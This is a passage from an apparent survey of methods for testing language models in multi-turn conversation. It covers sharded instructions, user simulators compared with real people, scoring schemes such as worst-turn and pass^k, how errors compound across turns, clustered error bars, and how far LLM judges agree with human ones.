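Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112% when models received a task in several messages (the sharded form) instead of one (the full form). Laban and colleagues conclude that models lose much more reliability than ability. The percentages exaggerate the contrast because unreliability started from a low base. In points, average aptitude fell from about 76 to 65, and unreliability rose from about 24 to 50.

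There is a bigger problem with the pass-or-fail tasks, where every run scores either 0 or 100. Arrange the ten scores from lowest to highest. Under linear interpolation, the usual way to calculate percentiles, the 90th percentile lies a tenth of the way from the ninth score to the tenth. The 10th percentile lies nine tenths of the way from the first score to the second. This gives:

| Successes in ten runs | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
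|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 to 8 | 20 to 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A model that succeeds eight times in ten and one that succeeds twice in ten have the same aptitude and unreliability. Other common percentile methods change only the rows for one and nine successes. In the worked example in the paper's appendix, tasks with six or seven successes in ten have full aptitude and full unreliability, which matches the table.

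Part of the finding therefore follows from the definitions. Suppose a model's chance of success on every task falls from 90% to 60%. Over ten runs, its expected aptitude stays at about 100, while its expected unreliability rises from about 30 to about 96. By these measures the model has lost only reliability, even though the only change is that it has become worse at every task. Unreliability can also fall as a model gets worse, because a model that fails every time is perfectly consistent.

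Aptitude and unreliability still provide information that the average doesn't. A model could average 60% by solving six of ten tasks every time and failing the other four every time, which would give an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. The high unreliability in the sharded form rules out that pattern and shows that models can often solve a task in conversation that they also often fail, so starting again may help. But unchanged aptitude matters little to someone who asks only once and whose chance of a correct answer has fallen from 90% to 30%.

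### Newer models

All 15 models in the original experiment came out in or before April 2025. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated the pass-or-fail tasks with GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, along with the older GPT-4o-mini. They ran each instruction five times in the full and sharded forms. The table gives the percentage correct in each:

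| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 74.2 → 51.4 | 83.2 → 39.4 | 98.3 → 78.4 |
| Database queries | 92.5 → 52.5 | 96.3 → 49.4 | 94.4 → 43.6 |
| API calls | 93.7 → 45.5 | 90.2 → 35.6 | 92.2 → 42.3 |
| Maths problems | 87.2 → 64.9 | 94.5 → 69.6 | 94.0 → 78.8 |
| Average | 86.9 → 53.6 | 91.1 → 48.5 | 94.7 → 60.8 |

(The paper gives GPT-5.2's full average as 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

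GPT-5.2's score fell more than that of GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model from 2024, when the task was split across several messages. DeepSeek's scores dropped fairly little on code and maths but by more than half on database queries and API calls. Both newer models came out at the end of 2025, and although they were better at following complete instructions, they still did worse when the instructions were split up. Stronger models have since replaced them, and we can't tell from these results how the replacements would do.

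Liu and colleagues also put the shards into a logical order, in case details arriving before the things they referred to had made the conversation confusing for any reader. GPT-4o-mini's sharded average was 53.6%, compared with 50.4% on the same four tasks in the original experiment, so a confusing order seems to explain little of the loss. However, they did not run the concatenated form, so their results don't separate the effect of rewording from the effect of conversation.

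Their measure of reliability is even stricter than the original. For each task, it is 1 minus the gap between the best and worst scores in five runs. On a pass-or-fail task, the result is 1 if all five runs agree and 0 otherwise. Averaged over such tasks, it is the share on which all five runs had the same outcome.

This makes it possible to check whether DeepSeek failed some tasks every time once they were sharded. Its five runs agreed on 54.2% of the sharded database tasks. On the other 45.8%, at least one run in five succeeded, so those tasks contributed at least 9.2 points to the average of 43.6%. That means DeepSeek solved at most 34.4% of the tasks every time and failed at least 19.8% every time. In the full form, by the same calculation, it failed at most 3.4% every time. Inconsistency therefore doesn't explain the whole loss on database queries. At least 16.4% of the tasks went from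 being solved in some or all of the runs to being failed in all five, though a few of those may have failed by chance.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). On maths, every model scored at least 30% lower in the sharded form than in the concatenated one. Microsoft's Phi-4, for instance, fell from 89.4% to 61.2%. The study is evidence that an independent team can reproduce the result, but weaker evidence that it applies to current models, since most of the models tested date from 2024.

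Their results also show why the concatenated form is necessary. On database queries, Llama 3.2 3B scored 54.5% in the full form, 33.2% in the concatenated form and 25.3% in the sharded form. Most of the drop came from the rewording, since the concatenated form is still a single message. Without the concatenated score, conversation would appear to have cut the model's score by more than half.

The scores for API calls also need some caution because the grading program requires a strict format. Chen and colleagues found that it often rejected replies from Phi-4 and OLMo 2 13B that were correct in substance. If models break the format more often when the task is given over several messages, formatting errors explain part of the drop in scores on this task.

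### When the last message is complete

TurnWiseEval, which Graf and colleagues published in March 2026, ends each conversation with a self-contained question from AlpacaEval, an existing set of single-turn requests. Each conversation has up to eight user messages. In one example, the user first asks about famous game-winning plays, then asks for a sports commentator's description of the last seconds of a championship.

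GPT-4.1 judges the replies in two ways. In the absolute mode, it compares the tested model's reply in conversation with GPT-4's reply to the question alone. The model's AlpacaEval score shows how well it does without the conversation, since that benchmark compares its reply to the question alone with the same GPT-4 reply. In the self mode, GPT-4.1 compares the model's reply in conversation with its own reply to the question alone, so a score of 50% means no difference.

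| Model | Question alone, against GPT-4 (%) | In conversation, against GPT-4 (%) | In conversation, against itself alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5 | 83.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.6 | 67.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 68.0 | 68.2 | 41.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1 | 52.4 | 34.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7 | 48.9 | 53.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 42.2 | 36.8 | 38.9 |
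| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.7 | 26.3 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 18.7 | 40.2 |

GPT-5 Chat lost five points in the absolute mode, and the judge preferred its stand-alone answers to its conversational ones about 60% of the time. The two modes can disagree. GPT-5 Nano did no worse against GPT-4 in conversation, but the judge usually preferred its stand-alone answers. One reason is that a win rate measures how often a reply is better, not by how much. If a model's replies get slightly worse in conversation but still beat GPT-4's, only the self mode will show the decline.

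Length may be another reason. The absolute mode's win rate corrects for judges' tendency to favour longer answers, but the self mode's does not. If models write shorter replies in conversation, they could therefore lose points in the self mode. Graf and colleagues report only one run of each evaluation, so small differences such as GPT-5.2's 1.3 points are weak evidence of a loss.

A more serious difficulty is that a 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the fixed history. GPT-5 Chat has to continue that conversation and may copy the older, weaker model's style. Its lower score would then reflect GPT-4's replies rather than the effect of having a conversation.

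Graf and colleagues tested whether the quality of the earlier replies mattered by replacing GPT-4's replies with ones from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an even weaker model. Scores changed by two points at most. The ranking stayed the same in the absolute mode, and only the top two swapped places in the self mode. This is reassuring, but they tested only six versions of Olmo 3 7B, a small model whose replies would suffer less from copying GPT-4 than a stronger model's would. Letting GPT-5 Chat continue from its own replies would be a better check.

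### Why one loss is so much larger

GPT-5.2's average score fell from 91.1% to 48.5% when Liu and colleagues sharded its instructions, splitting them across several messages. In TurnWiseEval's absolute mode, its score fell only from 83.5% to 82.1%. Both comparisons are matched, but the two tests differ in at least four ways that could make the sharded loss larger.

In a sharded conversation, the model has to collect details from several messages and often has to abandon an answer it has already given. In TurnWiseEval, it can answer well from the last message alone. Having to revise an answer seems to hurt performance more than the number of turns does. The translation result fits this explanation, since the models there continued from their own replies over five turns without any loss.

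A sharded conversation contains the tested model's own replies, so an early mistake can lead to more. TurnWiseEval uses a fixed history, which prevents this, so it could underestimate the performance loss in ordinary use.

How much a small mistake matters depends on how the task is graded. One wrong condition in a database query can turn a pass into a fail, while one weak sentence in a description of a championship may not change which reply the judge prefers. A five-point fall in win rate and a five-point fall in accuracy therefore don't represent the same decline in performance, and the difference between the two tests' losses doesn't measure the effect of missing information.

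Finally, Laban and colleagues tested analytical problems with definite requirements, not creative writing, whereas TurnWiseEval uses general chat requests. A user who adds details to a request for a poem may be happy with many results, and a model that started with a wrong assumption may have less to undo.

Laban and colleagues describe their setup as a stress test, not a measurement of natural conversation. They expect performance to drop more with real users, because they may be unclear or never supply all the details. The drop could also be smaller, because many people give most of the details at once or tell the model when it has gone wrong.

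A tester could measure how much each difference matters by varying one at a time, using the snowball problem and others like it. The user could give the full problem at the end of an unrelated conversation or reveal it in pieces. In either case, the earlier replies could come from the tested model or from another one. Grading all four combinations the same way would show whether the late details or the model's own mistakes do more harm.

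## Who supplies the user's side of the conversation

The user's messages in a multi-turn test can come from a script, a live user simulator, or real people. If testers script the messages in advance, they can also fix the assistant's earlier replies or let the tested model write its own. A simulator responds to whatever the tested model writes.

| Arrangement | Who writes the user's messages | Who writes the earlier replies | What stays the same for every tested model |
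|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted user, fixed history | The tester, in advance | The tester or another model, in advance | Everything before the graded reply |
| Scripted user, own history | The tester, in advance | The tested model | The user's messages |
| Live user simulator | Another language model, during the test | The tested model | The user's goal and information, and the simulator |
| Real people | People, during the test | The tested model | The task, if the tester assigns one |

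TurnWiseEval uses scripted user messages with a fixed history, MT-Bench and CMT-Eval use scripted user messages with the model's own history, and the sharding experiments use a live user simulator. In that order, the conversations become more like ordinary use, but it becomes harder to tell why two models' scores differ, because the models no longer receive the same messages.

### One conversation in three arrangements

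Suppose four friends rent a flat from 3 to 10 May at £120 a night, and one of them asks a model what each person owes. Seven nights cost £840, or £210 each. The second message adds a £60 cleaning fee, which raises each share to £225. In the third, Sam drops out, so the other three owe £300 each. But the model counts both the first and last dates and gets eight nights.

With a fixed history, the earlier replies give the correct amounts, £210 and £225. The tested model can multiply £225 by four, divide by three and get £300, so the tester never finds out that it miscounts nights.

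When the conversation history contains the model's own earlier replies, the model answers £240, then £255, then £340. The mistake stays in the conversation, and the scripted user turns move on to Sam anyway.

A live simulator can reinforce the mistake. After the first reply, it might write, "OK, so £960 for the flat, plus a £60 cleaning fee. What's that each?" The wrong total is now in the user's message as well as the model's, so the model may be even less likely to recount the nights. Another simulator might write, "Isn't that seven nights?", and the model would probably recover. The final score therefore depends partly on which simulator the tester chose.

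A script can also stop making sense. The tested model might sensibly respond to the first message by asking whether £120 is for the whole flat or per person. The script continues, "There's also a £60 cleaning fee. What does that make it?" The user has ignored the question, and "it" refers to an amount that nobody has mentioned. A live simulator could answer that the price covers the whole flat. Scriptwriters can avoid the problem by writing messages that make sense after any reply, as CMT-Eval tries to do, but then the user can't react to anything the model says.

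### How a live simulator works

A simulator's input includes information that the tested model can't see. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) separates what the user knows and wants (K) from how the user writes (W), which includes message length and care over grammar. The simulator generates the third user message from K, W and the conversation history (U₁, A₁, U₂, A₂). In the flat example, K includes the cleaning fee from the start, but the fee enters the tested model's input only when the simulator mentions it.

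It is hard to decide how much detail to give a user simulator. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that testers can't steer a simulator toward a task if it has no goal, while one that has every detail just repeats its instructions, so they used a general summary of what the user wants. For sharded tasks, which can't be solved without all their details, Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the full set of shards and had it choose and reword each one to fit the conversation without changing its content.

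A test also needs a way to end the conversation. In the sharding experiments, a program decides when. EvolIF, a test of instruction following, gives its simulated user limited patience. Other simulators output a special marker when they have nothing more to ask, but assistants prompted to play a user are bad at judging when to stop. Naous and colleagues compared where simulators and real users stopped, using an F1 score, which is high only if the simulator stops where the person did and seldom anywhere else. GPT-4o scored 1.4 out of 100, and no other prompted assistant scored above 15.3.

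The likely reason is that companies train assistants to be helpful, and a prompt doesn't fully override that training. In another of their tests, GPT-4o played a user who asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role only 39% of the time. Otherwise, it tried to answer the question it had just asked.

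Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's, using 343,951 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. The model scored 63.5 for ending conversations at the right point and stayed in the user's role 94% of the time.

### Whether simulation exaggerates failures

Laban and colleagues checked several hundred of their simulated conversations by hand. Fewer than 5% contained errors by the simulator or by the two other components, which identify and extract answers. In fewer than 2%, the error hurt the tested model. This is good evidence that the simulator followed its instructions, but a real user might have behaved quite differently.

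Laban and colleagues expect models to do worse with real users, who may never supply every detail and may wander off the subject. But the simulated user also never tells the model when it has made a wrong assumption. If a model says that Jay will need three hours to make his snowballs, the simulator can only reveal another shard, and it may choose the one about Jay's sister. The wrong answer stays unchallenged for longer than it would with an attentive person, so the test could overstate failures. This matters more if models go wrong by misjudging what users mean, as Liu and colleagues argue. Laban and colleagues concede that revealing one small detail at a time "can seem unrealistic and adversarial".

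One of their experiments gives the objection some support. When they added a final message repeating all the details, GPT-4o's average over four tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, compared with 93.0% when it got the full instruction at the start. A more helpful user recovered about half the loss, although the model also got an extra attempt, and few people would repeat everything they had said. Simulations alone can't settle the argument.

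### Simulated users compared with real ones

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) put 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU to two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. They then recruited people to answer the same questions with the models' help, and paid a small bonus for each correct answer. GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama when the models answered alone, but the gap was 9 points or less when people were using them.

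Users passed on the question almost word for word and submitted the model's answer in only 34% of the conversations. The study examined more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o, working alone, had got the question right in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in just 36% of these, so most of the users had not ignored a correct answer. Many had asked a related but different question, often one that left out something important.

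Chang and colleagues then had GPT-4o play the user, both as it was and after training it on human conversations about some of the questions. On the remaining questions, they measured how closely each method's accuracy matched the accuracy of real people using the same model:

| Method | Correlation when people used GPT-4o | Correlation when people used Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
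| Simulated user, untrained | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user, trained on human conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained user simulator predicted people's results worse than a single-turn test did, mainly because it didn't reproduce their mistakes. Training fixed much of this, but for Llama the trained simulator was only slightly better than asking the model directly. Adding a simulated user makes a test look more realistic but doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

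Dou and colleagues got better results by giving the simulator a detailed profile of each user. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine models for maths tutoring or for writing a document. They then simulated the same users and checked whether the models' ratings matched those from people. Adding profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. Profiles also made the simulated messages more lifelike. In tutoring, people averaged 15.5 words per message, the best simulator with a profile averaged 23.5, and a simulator without one averaged 89.5. A simulated tutoring conversation cost about 9 cents, against $5.33 for a real one.

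However, GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same real conversation that the simulator then imitated. The correlations therefore measure how well a simulator can reconstruct a user the researchers have already observed, which is easier than predicting what a new user will do. Tests with only a few real users can also be misleading, because two people who wrote about the same topic with the same model rated the interaction differently 78.5% of the time.

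*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared human users with simulated ones on τ-bench, in which the tested model works as a customer service agent and changes orders or bookings in a database. The study gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people and 31 user simulators, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

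The simulators were easier to deal with than people. Of the messages people wrote, 29.0% were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, and to try another approach instead of complaining when the agent went wrong. Zhou, Sun and colleagues argue that this cooperation inflates the scores, which is plausible, but they didn't vary each habit separately to see which ones matter. When they rewrote one simulator's prompt to make it more human, some of its habits improved, but it resembled people less overall.

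Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 of the retail tasks, with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They sorted the tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had failed all five, it succeeded 30.8% of the time.

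The second result may be partly due to chance. An agent that solves a task one time in ten will still fail it five times in a row 59% of the time, so some tasks in the hardest group were probably easier than they looked. This doesn't explain why the agent did worse with people on the moderately difficult tasks.

The errors were also uneven across groups, which a single simulated success rate does not show. White American participants who spoke Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time, compared with 39.4% for Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. Across difficulty levels, the simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

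Simulation was unreliable in medicine too. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had 1,298 people work through ten medical scenarios, some with help from one of three models. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated users, the models scored better, and the results varied less and correlated only weakly with those from people. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the human conversations and found that people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information.

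These comparisons mostly support the view that simulation makes models look better than they are, but they don't settle the argument about sharding. The simulators on τ-bench could give all the details at once, and often did. A sharding simulator has to hold details back, which could make it harder to work with than a real person. To find out, researchers would have to give people the sharded tasks and let them explain the problem in their own way.

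### Simulators trained on human messages

A simulator that produces lower scores isn't necessarily more realistic. Naous and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 65 of the sharding study's maths and coding tasks. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower score the better estimate of real performance, but no real people did these tasks. UserLM-8b also passed on only about 76% of the necessary information, compared with 85% for the GPT-4o simulator, and sometimes invented requirements, such as a ban on Python's built-in min and max functions. GPT-4o may have failed some tasks because the simulator changed them.

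On τ-bench, the agent succeeded less often when UserLM-8b or one of three other models trained to imitate people played the user than when real people did. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions. UserLM-8b sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

Evidence suggests that training a user simulator on human messages can make it more useful. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compares two assistants, one trained in conversations with a simulator that had learned from human data and the other with a model prompted to play the user. People preferred the first assistant in 57.3% of comparisons. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) introduces UserLM-2.0 but still reports a gap between the simulator's conversations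 and real ones.

### Whether rankings change with the simulator

Many testers mainly want to know which model is best, so a simulator can be too easy or too hard as long as it is equally so for every model. The choice of simulator does affect scores. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the simulator on the full set of 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

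Rankings seem steadier than scores when the simulated user changes. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) measures how often users accept an assistant's suggestions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest acceptance rate of four assistants with each of three simulators, although its rate was 49.5% with one and about 80% with the other two. In *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025), a test of referring patients to the right hospital department, the pattern of results stayed largely the same when DeepSeek-Chat replaced GPT-4o as the patient.

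*EIBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to people's emotions, found a clear exception. Each of its two simulators, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave a higher score to its own model. Without those models, the two simulators' rankings correlated at 0.93. Their correlations with a ranking by people were lower, at 0.82 and 0.70. Simulators can thus agree with each other more than with people, so a second simulator is a poor substitute for checking some of the results with real users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

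Automatic checks of simulators can miss this kind of favouritism. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into a simulator and tested it with four existing sets of checks. No set detected more than six faults, and all four missed an instruction to favour one agent, which changed the agents' ranks. The researchers' own checks detected all ten, but they had designed those checks in response to these gaps. Of the six simulators they evaluated with their checks, none was best on every measure.

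Realism scores can also improve for the wrong reasons. The simulator in that study normally wrote more messages than real users did, so a fault that cut its conversations short improved its scores on some measures. In *ToolTurns* (2026), an LLM judge rated simulated users higher than the reference dialogues (0.851 against 0.772), partly because the simulated conversations were longer.

### What logs of real conversations can show

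People in a study know that they are taking part, and they usually work on a task that someone else chose. Logs record how users behave on their own tasks, including how they phrase requests, how much they leave out and how often they follow up with a correction. Logs are therefore a good source of realistic messages, but a poor way to measure how a model's performance changes over a conversation, because users decide when to stop.

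Suppose 80 people bring a model easy problems and 20 bring hard ones. At any turn, the model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 30% of the time. It solves 78 of the 100 problems at the first turn, and those users leave. Of the 22 who try again, 14 have hard problems, so the success rate in the log should fall from 78% to 52% at the second turn, although the model is just as good at each kind of problem. If the people with hard problems gave up and left instead, the rate could rise. Testers can avoid this by giving every model the same tasks and counting all of them, including those where the conversation ends early.

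A log doesn't reliably show why a user left the conversation. Naous and colleagues note that users usually stop without giving feedback. A satisfied user and one who has given up can therefore leave identical records. Chang and colleagues point out that logs also don't include a statement of what the user really wanted or a correct answer to grade against.

Testers can't simply replay a recorded user's messages to a new model, because the user's second message responds to the old model's first reply. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues instead extract the user's goal, requirements and habits from the recording, then have a simulator play that user with the new model. This brings back the uncertainties of simulation. Training a simulator on logs also adds a privacy risk, because the simulator may reproduce personal details that real users typed.

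## How a conversation is scored

A test conversation may contain 50 replies, which the tester has to turn into a score. That score depends on which replies get a grade, who or what grades them, and how the tester combines the grades. Different choices can change how models rank, even on the same transcripts.

### What gets a grade

Some tests grade only the last reply. In one MultiChallenge conversation, a user looking for a restaurant mentions that their girlfriend has a nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues have the grader check only whether any of the recipes in the last reply contain nuts. This method takes little effort and tests one ability precisely, but it can't show how the model would have handled the earlier turns, because those are fixed in advance.

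*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) has 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, and an LLM judge checks every reply against all the constraints in force at that point. Checking every reply takes far more computation, but it shows when a model starts to break constraints.

A judge can also give the whole conversation one grade, which can catch a contradiction between two replies that each look fine alone. *ConvBench* (2024), a test of models that read images as well as text, graded three-turn conversations both turn by turn and as a whole. The whole-conversation grades were generally lower than the average of the three turn grades, perhaps because one weak reply lowered the judge's opinion of the rest.

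### Programs, preferences and rubrics

A program can grade anything that someone can write as an exact rule. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese test with conversations of 12 to 76 turns, uses a program to check requirements such as numbered recipe steps and no parentheses. The program always grades the same reply the same way, but it can reject a good answer in an unexpected format. To look for such mistakes, the researchers ran it on replies that deserved full marks and on copies with errors added.

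Open-ended replies need a judge. Zheng and colleagues note that scoring each reply separately may miss small differences, and that the scores may shift when the judge model changes. Comparing replies in pairs takes many more comparisons as models are added. Ten models make 45 pairs for every question, and 20 make 190. SuperCLUE avoided this by comparing every model with ChatGPT.

A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller ones. Hy-MultiTurn averages about 30 criteria per conversation, and Ye and colleagues report both the weighted share of criteria that the replies meet and the share of replies that meet every criterion. GPT-5.5 scored highest on both measures, with 77.2% and 41.1%. Tencent's Hy3 beat ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro by 67.2% to 62.9% on the first measure. They were roughly level on the second, where Hy3's 24.4% was behind Doubao's 25.5% by about two conversations out of 209.

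Partial credit can also hide a serious mistake, so in some of these tasks one central error reduces the whole score to zero. A model that recommends lilies to a cat owner gets no credit for its other suggestions, because lilies are poisonous to cats.

### From turn scores to one number

Suppose two models each have the same two conversations, and a judge scores every reply out of 10. In the first conversation, the user is planning a dinner for a guest with a nut allergy. Model A suggests an almond cake at the third turn.

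| Conversation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a dinner | 9, 9, 2, 9 | 7, 7, 7, 7 |
| Writing a job application | 9, 9, 8, 9 | 7, 8, 7, 6 |

Let N be the number of conversations, T the number of turns in each, and sᵢₜ the score for turn t of conversation i. If 6 is the pass mark, let pᵢₜ be 1 if sᵢₜ is 6 or more and 0 otherwise. The symbol Σ means "add up" and Π means "multiply together".

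| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean turn score | Σᵢ Σₜ sᵢₜ ÷ (N × T) | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Worst turn, averaged over conversations | Σᵢ minₜ(sᵢₜ) ÷ N | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Accuracy at turn t (here t = 3) | Σᵢ pᵢₜ ÷ N | 50% | 100% |
| All turns correct | Σᵢ (Πₜ pᵢₜ) ÷ N | 50% | 100% |

Model A has the higher mean score but the lower worst-turn score. MT-Bench uses the mean, while *MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which has about three turns per conversation, uses the worst turn. Bai and colleagues argue that when turns are closely related, one failed reply can ruin the conversation. They also wanted to stop models from raising their scores by imitating the good replies in the test's fixed conversation history.

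The argument for scoring a conversation by its worst turn is convincing when the user is planning a dinner and one dish could harm a guest. It is weaker when the conversation moves between unrelated questions, because a bad answer about tax doesn't spoil a good one about gardening. The lowest score also tends to drop as conversations get longer, even if the model is equally good throughout, because there are more chances for a low score. And if the judge wrongly gives one reply a 2 and scores the rest higher, the whole conversation gets a 2.

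Accuracy at each turn is the best of these measures for finding a decline. A model that passes 100% of first turns and 80% of last turns could have the same mean as one that passes 90% throughout.

A further measure concerns repeated runs of the whole task. *τ-bench* (2024), the customer service test, introduced pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds in all of k independent attempts. If a model has succeeded in c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

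pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. The tester then averages this over all tasks. With eight successes in ten runs and k = 2, the result is 28 ÷ 45, or 62%. With two successes it is 1 ÷ 45, or 2%. Pass^k thus separates two cases that have identical aptitude and unreliability.

Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, which is slightly too high on average because it allows the same successful run to count as both attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns against a more serious mistake, which is to average over tasks before squaring. If a model always solves one task and never solves another, its true pass^2 is 50%, but squaring its average success rate gives 25%.

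### How small error rates add up

A model can pass most turns and still make a mistake in many conversations. If it passes 97% of turns and its errors are independent, its chance of getting through T turns without a mistake is 0.97ᵀ. That is about 54% for 20 turns and 22% for 50. To complete 90% of 20-turn conversations without a mistake, the model would have to pass about 99.5% of turns.

Errors are rarely independent. Some conversations are harder than others, and when the history contains the model's own replies, one mistake can cause the next. Suppose a model passes 99% of turns in easy conversations and 95% in hard ones, with equal numbers of each. It passes 97% of turns on average, and about 59% of its 20-turn conversations have no errors, compared with 54% if every turn had the same 97% chance of passing.

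If a model's accuracy is 97% at each of 20 turns, anywhere from 40% to 97% of its conversations could be faultless. The share is 97% if the same 3% of conversations fail at every turn. It is 40% if no conversation fails more than once, because the failures are then spread over 60% of conversations, 3% for each of the 20 turns. A tester therefore has to count the faultless conversations to know their share, since it can't be calculated from the average accuracy.

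The share of conversations completed without a mistake doesn't show how well a model recovers from one. Suppose two models each have a 3% chance of making their first mistake at any turn. One recovers immediately and goes on passing 97% of turns, while the other fails every turn after its first mistake. Both complete 54% of 20-turn conversations without a mistake, but the second passes only 74% of turns overall.

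### Why turns are not independent samples

Dependence between turns also affects error bars, which show how much a score might change if the tester chose other conversations of the same kind. For n independent pass-or-fail results with average p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

Suppose a model passes 90% of turns in 50 conversations of 20 turns each. Treating these as 1,000 independent results gives a 95% confidence interval of ±1.9 percentage points. But a model that misunderstands the user at the start of a conversation may fail ten turns for that one reason. Those ten failures provide much less information than failures in ten different conversations.

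Survey researchers have a correction for this, the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models. If ρ is the correlation between two results from the same group and m is the number of results per group, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of

1 + ρ(m − 1).

With a correlation of 0.2 between turns of the same conversation, the factor is 4.8. The 1,000 turns then provide as much information as about 208 independent ones, and the interval widens to ±4.1 points. If all the turns in a conversation passed or failed together, the interval would be ±8.3 points, the same as for 50 single questions.

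Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar problem in reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On one of them, DROP, the correct standard error was about three times the one that treated every question as independent. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the extra variation within groups:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (independent) + Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ÷ n².

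Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different results i and j from the same group. For conversations of equal length, a tester can get nearly the same result by averaging the scores within each conversation and treating those averages as the data.

Repeated runs need the same correction, because ten runs of one conversation reduce the effect of the model's random word choices but are still only one conversation. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that clustered standard errors need about 50 groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that confidence intervals based on these errors are unreliable on small tests and recommends a Bayesian model of the groups instead. MT-Bench has 160 turns but only 80 conversations, so small differences between models on it mean little.

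Comparing two models conversation by conversation is more precise than comparing their overall scores, because both models tend to struggle with the same conversations. If each score has a standard error of 2 points and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the difference has a standard error of 2 points, compared with 2.8 if the scores were independent. Even with this method, Ye and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's lead over Grok 4.5 on Hy-MultiTurn, 77.2% to 75.8%, could easily have been due to chance.

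### How far to trust the judge

Error bars like these don't include mistakes by the grader. Many researchers check an LLM judge against people, though in their survey Li and colleagues list some multi-turn tests, such as MT-Eval, with no such check. The published figures look similar but measure different things:

| Test | Source | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (2023) | Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4's and people's choice of the better reply, without ties | 85% the same |
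| SuperCLUE (2023) | Xu and colleagues | Models' win rates according to GPT-4 and to people | Correlation of 0.80 |
| SC-Safety (2023) | Xu and colleagues | Safety grades from 1 to 3 | 77% the same, 85% within one point |
| MT-Bench-101 (2024) | Bai and colleagues | GPT-4's and experts' evaluations | 87% agreement |
| MultiChallenge (2025) | Sirdeshmukh and colleagues | Pass-or-fail verdicts | 93% the same |
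| SEQUOR (2026) | Canaverde and colleagues | Four judges' verdicts on replies written to follow or break a constraint | 91.5% to 94.9% correct |
| Hy-MultiTurn (2026) | Ye and colleagues | Three LLM judges' verdicts on single criteria | 94.1% the same |

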